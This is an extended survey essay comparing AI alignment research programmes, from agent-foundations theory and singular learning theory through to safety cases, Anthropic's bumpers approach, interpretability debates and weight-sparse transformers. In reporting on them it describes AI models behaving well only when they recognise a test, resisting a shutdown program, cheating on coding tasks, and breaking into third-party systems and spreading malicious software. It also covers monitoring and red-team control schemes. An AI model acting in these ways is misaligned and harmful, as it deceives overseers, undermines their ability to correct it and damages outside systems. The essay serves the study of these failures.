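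Language models do not search for proofs before they act, and it is hard to imagine one losing five dollars this way. The problem is more relevant to a system that reasons carefully about its own code and might rewrite it. With a finished theory of agents, builders could define exactly what alignment means for such a system and check a design against that definition before building it. MIRI's writings imply an order for this work, though they do not set out numbered stages. Researchers would first resolve the confusions, then state the alignment problem precisely, then find methods of building AI that are transparent from the start. Developers would use those methods to build systems with limited tasks before attempting fully autonomous ones.

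### What MIRI concluded

In 2017 MIRI began to look for such methods as an alternative to the usual way of training networks. It wrote software to test its ideas and kept most of the details private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI gave up the project partly because Soares expected advanced AI to arrive before the work could be finished.

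MIRI's more theoretical research continued for a while. It produced, among other things, infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. But in its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave and continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected significant results in time. MIRI wrote in its end-of-year update for 2024 that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI research.

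This is a judgement about the timetable, and MIRI still thinks that people need the knowledge. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* proposes a halt until humanity's understanding has drastically changed, which is a kind of gate. The update also acknowledges that regulators might have trouble telling when it was safe to continue. It mentions Soares's alternative of making people more intelligent first, partly because success at that would be easier to recognise.

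A reader of that update thought MIRI was too pessimistic. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same background. Conceptual progress can also be sudden. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a fair point, but nobody can plan on a breakthrough like Einstein's. A reader of the June newsletter objected on more practical grounds that a pause is useful only if people use it for something, so an organisation that wants one should also want to fund this research.

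### Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has kept working on the theory. The 2023 version of *The Plan* starts with resolving basic confusions about agency and abstraction. This should allow interpretability that works reliably on new systems. Researchers would then search an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and redirect the system's existing problem-solving ability towards it.

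The plan depends on the AI having concepts that people can recognise. Wentworth thinks many concepts are natural, so very different minds would arrive at them. His 2025 update of *The Plan* uses a gas in a box as an example. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help with prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to summarise a litre of air, which contains more than 10²² molecules, with the same three numbers.

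Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell made this idea more precise with what they call natural latents. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 10,000 times. Either the first 5,000 tosses or the last 5,000 are enough to estimate closely how often it lands heads. Anyone who already knows that frequency learns nothing more about the second half from the first. A summary that meets both conditions contains all the information the parts share, so two observers who each find one should be able to translate between their concepts.

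By the 2025 update, the two were building mainly on this work and looking for the next result to build on. Their theory identifies which quantities belong in a high-level description, but gives little guidance on how to represent them or what laws connect them. For a gas, it would pick out energy and volume without supplying the gas laws. Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical diagrams consist of parts joined by lines. One reader suggested that people draw diagrams only of things simple enough for a human mind. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. If so, some concepts that seem natural may only be convenient for people.

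Another reader doubted that the plan would work for the concepts that matter most. Any observer needs the concept of a gas's energy, the reader argued, but love and humour may depend on having a humanlike mind. The same reader thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples and making little progress given the time he expected to have. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* calls Wentworth and Lorell's progress very promising, but warns that researchers who start too far from practice won't reach it in time, and gives some work on agent foundations as an example. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only 1 to 10 full-time researchers.

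Wentworth also wants to train networks on the real world and find out how its structure ends up inside them. For that he needs a theory of learning, and he thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, will probably be part of the foundation.

### How data choose between solutions

Training can often succeed in more than one way. The small adding network, for example, could get its training sums right either by memorising them or by using a general method. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes which solution the data favour. It treats each solution as a region of similar parameter settings and gives the region a free energy:

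F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The learning coefficient λ measures how complex the solution is. The free energy F measures how improbable the region is given the data, so the region with the lowest F is the most probable. A region whose F is 10 lower than another's is about 22,000 times as probable.

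The learning coefficient, λ, depends on how precisely the parameters have to be set. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The settings with a loss below a small number ε form a disc with area πε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller. If the loss is a², so that b makes no difference, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip of width 2√ε, and the same change makes it only ten times narrower. In general, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ, so λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In a simpler statistical model, λ would be half the number of parameters. It is usually much less in neural networks because they have many parameters that can change together without changing the output.

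Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.45 and a λ of 50.

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 795 |
| 7,100 | 3,639 | 3,638 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,961 |

With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is much more probable even though it is less accurate. The two are about equally probable at 7,100 examples. Beyond that, the accurate one is more probable, because its advantage in loss grows with the number of examples, n, while the penalty for its complexity grows only with log n. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower λ is always more probable.

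This matters for safety because a model that behaves well in training might have learned either to be honest or to be honest only when someone is checking. The developers would want to know which solution is simpler, as measured by λ, and how to change the data so that training favours honesty.

However, the formula assumes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting against all the data. Real training starts from one setting and moves in small steps. The adding network memorised first, although a general method was available, and the formula doesn't predict how long training takes to move from memorising to the general method. A reader of Wentworth's update made this objection. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, training would have to find it by luck, and the number of steps needed would be exponential in 1,000. If each group of 50 parts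 is useful by itself, the exponent depends on 50 instead. The reader had not worked this out properly, but the difference could determine which solutions a network ever reaches.

### Watching networks develop

Developmental interpretability uses these ideas to study how a network changes during training. Nobody can calculate λ for a large network directly, so researchers estimate it by making many small changes to the trained parameters and seeing how much worse the network gets:

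λ ≈ (n ÷ log n) × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

The estimate can be wrong if researchers sample the nearby settings badly. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau checked the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because theory gives the correct value for those. Their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters into five stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then longer common phrases. Later it formed a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In one stage the estimate of λ fell while the model was still improving, so the model was apparently also becoming simpler.

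Changes in λ could help developers decide when to look inside a network, since they may show that it is reorganising. They don't show what has changed, so the researchers needed other tests to identify the phrases and the circuit. The models that developers most want to understand are thousands of times larger than the one tested. The programme starts with networks whose answers are known, then moves to small transformers and finally to the largest models, but most of the evidence comes from the first two stages.

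In 2026, another group proposed developmental cognitive interpretability, which would predict a system's motives from its training without first working out its circuits. The group trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a black plus sign, and then a different one, such as a red circle. Each agent saw only two of the 24 combinations of shape and colour during training. The researchers then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent went to.

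There are 276 possible pairs, but the researchers could summarise an agent's choices with just 24 scores, one for each kind of object. The chance of choosing an object with score a over one with score b was:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the agent chooses the first object about 73 per cent of the time. The group could also predict the scores of agents whose training sequence it had not used to build the method. A developer with a finished theory of this kind could compare several training plans and reject the dangerous ones before running any of them. The group next wants to try the method on language models, starting with simple training that gives a model a character. It has not yet shown that the method works on them, and a language model can act on far more motives than simple preferences such as a liking for red objects.

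### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a broader theory is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the physics of moving objects. They see complexity as the obstacle, since nothing about the training process is hidden.

Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. In a two-layer linear network with a suitable starting point, the strength a with which the network has learned each pattern follows its own equation:

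da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here s is the pattern's full strength in the data, and t is training time in suitable units. Suppose one pattern has a strength of 4 and another a strength of 1, and the network starts with a = 0.001 for both. At t ≈ 1.04, the network has learned half of the strong pattern but less than 1 per cent of the weak one. It doesn't reach half of the weak pattern until t ≈ 3.45. Each pattern seems to appear suddenly after a long wait, although the equation contains no sudden change. Networks used in practice also often learn simple things before complicated ones.

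Physicists also simplify problems by imagining infinitely many particles, and learning theorists similarly imagine infinitely wide networks. These theorists found that such a network can learn in two different ways. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with 3. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its parameters grew and lined up with the three neurons it was copying. When they multiplied it by 30, the parameters hardly moved, though the error still fell. Someone looking for features would probably find three in the first case and very little in the second.

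The other evidence consists of simple empirical laws (such as scaling laws), methods for choosing training settings, and behaviour that recurs in very different networks. A mature theory would let builders calculate which data and settings to use, and could give mechanistic interpretability a firmer foundation. The paper compares the two fields to physics and biology. It sets goals for the theory but no limits on what developers may build in the meantime, and it acknowledges that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Each solvable model captures one aspect of learning, and nobody has combined them.

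I̶ also doubt that this is the kind of theory that safety needs most.

Learning mechanics mainly aims to predict averages, and its supporters prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule is, because no single molecule matters. However, a single action by an AI model can be catastrophic and barely change its average behaviour, as when a model behaves well a million times and then sabotages a power station. The Alignment Research Center's work on estimating a network's behaviour from its structure is partly an attempt to deal with such rare events.

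### Who else could use the theory

A theory of learning would help anyone who trains networks. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance for the same computing power among its benefits, and scaling laws already help companies decide how to use their computing power. If the theory speeds up progress towards superintelligence as much as it speeds up progress on safety, a staged programme gains nothing from it unless developers also agree to wait.

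MIRI dealt with this danger by keeping its work private by default from 2017 onwards, which had the same drawback as Conjecture's secrecy. Another approach is to choose research questions carefully. One researcher who expects future AI to learn as the human cortex does argues that people should work out how to give such a system good motives before they work out its learning algorithm. Knowing how to give it good motives would be useful for safety even if AI never got more capable, whereas knowing the algorithm would mostly make AI more capable. By that standard, the theory of agents is the safer subject to publish on, though it has also produced less for the effort put into it.

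AI may speed up work on the theory as well as the development of AI systems. AI systems can already prove difficult theorems, and Wentworth expects to hand over some of the work if time is short. He still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because someone has to distinguish real progress from plausible rubbish. For example, people have to judge whether natural latents are the right thing to prove theorems about, even if a proof checker can confirm the theorems.

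## The case for learning from each generation instead

Opponents of the four programmes can point out that none of them is close to its goal, while AI companies have kept releasing more capable models. If deep understanding won't come before very powerful AI does, people who insist on having it first have no plan for the systems that companies will build.

Waiting might also teach researchers less than they hope, because some safety problems don't exist in weaker systems. For years, people predicted that AI models would notice when they were being tested and change their behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write that nobody saw more than minor signs of this before 2025. Researchers who had stopped in 2022 to study that year's models would have had no real example of this behaviour.

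The rival programme is to build a system, test it, correct its faults and apply the lessons to the next one. Developers would use partial understanding where it helps, but they wouldn't wait for more before building.

### DeepMind's plan for each new model

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's version of this approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They think companies could plausibly build powerful AI by 2030, so they want safeguards that a developer could quickly add to existing training methods. They plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. The narrower scope makes the plan easier to defend but leaves out part of what the staged programmes were meant to cover.

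The plan relies on the continuity assumption of Shah and colleagues, who expect no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They make no assumption about calendar time, since AI might automate research and leave little time between generations.

Under this proposal, developers would test each new model for dangerous abilities and prepare safeguards before those abilities appear. Releasing a system and fixing problems after they occur works for ordinary faults, but the proposal's supporters reject it for anything that could significantly harm humanity.

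One line of defence is training. People can't always tell whether a very capable model's answer is good, so a second copy of the model would look for flaws in it and explain them to a human judge. Developers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and add them to its training. The other is to treat the model like an employee the company doesn't trust. It gets limited access, and a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious actions to a more capable one that uses more. A "red team" then tries to get past the safeguards.

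The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a model will not knowingly cause severe harm:

| Argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests of its abilities | May soon stop being true |
| People would notice a harmful action and stop it | Red-team attempts to do harm with the model | The AI monitors may also be misaligned |
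| Training gave the model the intended goal | The training process | The model may meet situations unlike its training |
| The model produces only safe outputs | Analysis of how it works | Nobody is close to being able to show this |

Developers can therefore go ahead without the last kind. Shah and colleagues still recommend investing in theories of agents, the science of deep learning and formal methods, because these might offer more safety in the long run. They disagree with MIRI about whether developers should wait for the results.

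### Bumpers

Bowling alleys put bumpers along the gutters so that a beginner's badly aimed ball still reaches the pins. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes something similar for the first AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. Its author expresses a personal view, but the idea has already shaped major parts of the company's safety research. Developers would repeat these steps:

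1. Train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with the best available methods.
2. Audit it several times along the way, with many different methods at once. Interpretability is one of them.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause, such as badly labelled data or a task that rewarded cheating.
4. Go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.
5. When the warning signs have gone, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious new warning sign means going back to step 3.

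Anthropic did a little of this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The author expects developers' understanding to be "more like today's ML engineering than today's aerospace engineering", and thinks they cannot develop a theory in the short term that predicts whether a given attempt will succeed. The proposal assumes only the weaker claims that current training methods can work and that some known technique would catch a dangerous failure in time. Developers would rely on half a dozen largely independent checks no longer finding problems, instead of on understanding.

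The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the checks are. If six checks each miss half of all misaligned models and their errors are independent, one misaligned model in 64 will pass all six. If all six miss the same models, half of all misaligned models will pass.

It also depends on how often training goes wrong. Let m be the share of attempts that produce a misaligned model and q the chance that such a model passes. If aligned models always pass, then:

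P(misaligned, given that it passed) = mq ÷ (mq + 1 − m)

With q at 1/64 and half of the attempts going wrong, about 1.5 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99 attempts in 100 go wrong, the figure is about 61 per cent. A model that passes on the hundredth attempt therefore deserves much less trust than one that passes on the second. The checks may also get worse with use, because developers keep whichever changes to training make the warning signs disappear. According to the proposal, developers might safely repeat the process thousands of times with excellent versions of all the checks, but a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three of them.

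This programme also has a gate, since developers are supposed to keep retraining until the model passes. If each attempt is slow and expensive, they will need competitors and regulators to give them the time. The proposal therefore still raises the question of whether anyone would wait, though its supporters expect the wait to be shorter.

### Nanda and Gao

In both plans, interpretability is one tool among several, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether it should be more than that. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In December 2025, Nanda's team explained why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering.

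The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly found no misbehaviour in this model, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on one pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The direction might also have carried some concept related to misbehaviour, which would have inflated the 8 per cent figure. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers have to check.

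The team now recommends choosing a measurable task on current models, where success would be progress towards a real safety goal, and trying the easiest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutting down came first, and the model always complied. Their prediction succeeded without any knowledge of the model's circuits. But when another group gave the same instruction to some of OpenAI's programming models, those models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

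Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gave his personal reply a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily misunderstand what is happening. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often reveals several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Developers can judge whether a safety method will keep working if they know why it works, but may get no warning before it fails if they only know that it worked last time.

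Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use less strict ones and have plenty of room to improve. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in networks it trained to be easier to understand, so the comparison is not exact.

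### Are networks too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Nanda's team in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a neural network is a complex system, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that following neurons will explain an AI system.

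Proponents of learning from each generation also argue that a paragraph probably can't explain an advanced model. The model's file takes up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also cite the field's past results as evidence. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the neurons performed worse when the task's format changed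 slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and adjust patterns spread across many neurons, without tracing the mechanism behind them.

In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts defends the field's record. He cites a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time, and language-model designs that researchers improved after discovering how networks copy earlier text. These advances mostly made networks perform better, so they are weaker evidence that interpretability makes networks safer.

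The argument about size works against a one-paragraph explanation, but Olah expected an explanation as long as the Linux kernel, which people would consult a piece at a time. A reader of Gao's post raised a better objection. To answer even one question about a network with certainty, someone has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. That requires knowing the whole network, which no human mind can hold. People could settle for answers that are probably right, but then the ambitious approach starts to look like the pragmatic one.

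Gao's case depends on two premises: that methods without deep understanding will eventually fail, and that near-complete explanations are likely enough to be worth a large bet. Nanda's team thinks complete explanations are unnecessary and doubts that researchers will get them in time. The team would also measure progress by whether explanations help with a task, rather than, as Gao does, by how closely they reproduce a network's activity. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the idea that networks work through mechanisms people can understand.

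The practical disagreement between Nanda and Gao is smaller than this suggests. Nanda's team wants some researchers to continue with reverse engineering, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained more broadly that most safety researchers no longer even aim at something that could solve the problem. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. That is probably true, but it doesn't help much if small improvements can't solve the problem.

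### Letting AI do the research

According to the bumpers proposal, its approach will probably start failing once AI systems reason much better than people do. By then, developers should have AI systems as capable as human experts, and these systems could do much of the safety research. Shah and colleagues would also use AI to speed up this research, but automating it is not their main aim.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) described a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving harmful help to users who disguise their requests. The models to be corrected were small, with about 2 to 7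 billion parameters.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code against the rules, which banned copying behaviour from a stronger model or using the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

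The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

If a model answers honestly 40 per cent of the time and training raises this to 70 per cent, the method has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third would score about 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 63. A method that brought no improvement on even one test would score zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

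The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the longer simulated conversations the researchers tested. When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

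The comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to propose an idea but couldn't try it and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts on noisy tests. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. They also excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 records of the agents' work, or about 38, in which their monitoring caught cheating, but it may have missed other cases.

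In a further experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and its scores on the ten failures approached those of the released model. So the methods can work on larger models too. But people had already identified each problem and written tests for it, so the agents didn't have to work out what was worth measuring. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up correction once someone has done that.

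### Why tests and AI researchers may not be enough

People who want understanding first can also cite the Sonnet 4.5 case, because Anthropic's researchers had to work inside the model to correct a misleading test result. If a later model recognises tests in a way that researchers can't find or remove, developers may see the same perfect result and be unable to correct it. Running more tests wouldn't help much if the model recognised all of them. This problem would weaken three of the four arguments in DeepMind's safety cases, because those three rely mostly on behaviour or on the training process.

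The other difficulty is that someone has to judge the research that AI systems produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this research could go wrong even if no AI system sabotages it. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so AI systems could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would know to stop if the research had visibly failed, but if the errors went unnoticed, they would build the next system in the false belief that they had made it safe.

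For example, an agent might write a long argument that a new model has no dangerous goals. People could check its calculations and rerun its experiments but still miss that the experiments measured the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems with existing tests, which they contrast with harder tasks such as finding out what a model secretly knows. The staged programmes are meant to provide understanding for those harder tasks, so people would still need to understand the answers even if AI did the work.

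### What developers' agents did in 2026

Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, have attacked outside systems. Anthropic found four incidents in which they broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it.

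Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company at first described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. This supports the complaint that developers can't rely on behaviour and written reasoning alone. But the interpretability methods available in 2026 gave only weak evidence about what the model believed.

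Each model was working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence or coordinate with other agents, so the incidents do not show that the models had secret goals of their own. The models were running without the safeguards that protect released versions, and the attacks would probably not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet.

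Anthropic then added tests for this behaviour, as the iterative approach recommends. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

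## Networks trained to be legible, and what legibility costs

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's researchers had only weak evidence of what Mythos 5 had believed, and nobody had trained the model to make its beliefs easy to find. Some developers instead try to make a network legible by training it from the start so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. This makes the network less capable or requires extra computation and labour. Developers give up very little by following a staged programme if these drawbacks are small. If they are large, an understood system will always be weaker than a black box that someone else could build for the same money.

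### Rudin and Sutton

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without showing that it exists. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately, and anyone can apply it by hand. Data like these usually allow many models of similar accuracy, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an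 interpretable model, which would mean they don't know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using one.

Rudin's examples show that the trade-off isn't universal, but they are weak evidence about language models. Court records already consist of things people understand, such as a defendant's age, while a language model receives a string of tokens, few of which mean much on their own.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of training by reward, draws a less welcome conclusion from 70 years of AI research: general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that uses more of it soon does better. For example,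 the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had been trying to encode what strong players know.

This counts heavily against cognitive emulation, which needs people to write down how experts think. Its implications are less clear for a network trained in the usual way but under an extra constraint, because such a network still learns from data and improves with more computation. Whether it can keep up with unconstrained networks depends on how large a disadvantage the constraint imposes and whether that disadvantage grows with scale.

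### Holding most weights at zero

A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost all the weights are in use, so every neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with most of the connections missing. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one in 1,000 left. Having so few connections makes it harder for a network to spread one concept over many neurons.

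The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they ran a second round of training to find which parts the model could do without. They froze those parts at their average activity, which left the smallest circuit that still did the task to a set standard. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

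The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits, but it did badly when they removed only the circuits.

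Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. A list inside another list, with two opening brackets in ten tokens, averages 0.2, and a simple list, with one opening bracket in ten tokens, averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average is also 0.1, and the model should output only one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this error, and they did. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability.

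The researchers used the mechanism to predict a failure in a situation they had not tested, which is the kind of understanding the staged programmes need. But explaining each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

### A hundred to a thousand times the computation

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. Better methods could reduce this, but some of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect to train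 a frontier model this way.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, which suggests that scale might help. But the team had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists that limit and the high cost of training as problems.

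Gao, who led the work, doesn't present it mainly as a way to build AI. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he writes of its "terrible cost" and calls the need to train a special model a downside that he accepts because the circuits are so clean. His team would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and learn from them what to look for in larger dense ones. The team has also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with a translator between their internal activity. When the researchers changed the kind of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. If this works for a narrow but important subject such as deception, developers could use sparse training only where they most need legibility.

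### Small circuits that mislead

The independent evidence is mixed. Jacob Drori trained his own sparse models on simple stories for *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). He found that they had clearly smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, while only two of the sparse models did on the third. He also found that a small circuit can misrepresent the model it came from.

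In one task, the model is given the start of a sentence, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and has to add "him" or "her" to match the first name. In all the examples Drori used to find circuits, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two methods give different answers only if both names have the same gender. On such sentences, one of the original models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it was mostly using the first name. Yet many of the circuits that Drori extracted from it gave the right pronoun almost no probability, so someone who studied one of them would have learned about a method that the model wasn't using.

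Drori also tested a nonsensical version of the task, in which the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95 per cent accurate, compared with about ten parts for an ordinary pronoun task. So the search can create a circuit by removing the right parts from a network that never did the task. Drori replaced the deleted parts with zeros, whereas OpenAI used averages, which he thinks might have given more faithful circuits. He blames the search, not the sparse training, but the 16-fold figure depends on a search of this kind, and nobody yet knows how much of it would remain with a stricter one.

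Other researchers have avoided the search by looking at weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in dense models. There is also some evidence that developers may not need sparse training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described as sparsely with the model's neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. But a short list of neurons is useful only if people can tell what each one does.

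### Routing answers through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model must, before answering, express its input as concepts that people have named. To identify a bird, for example, it might first estimate the wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those estimates alone. A user who sees that it got the beak shape wrong can correct that estimate and get a new answer.

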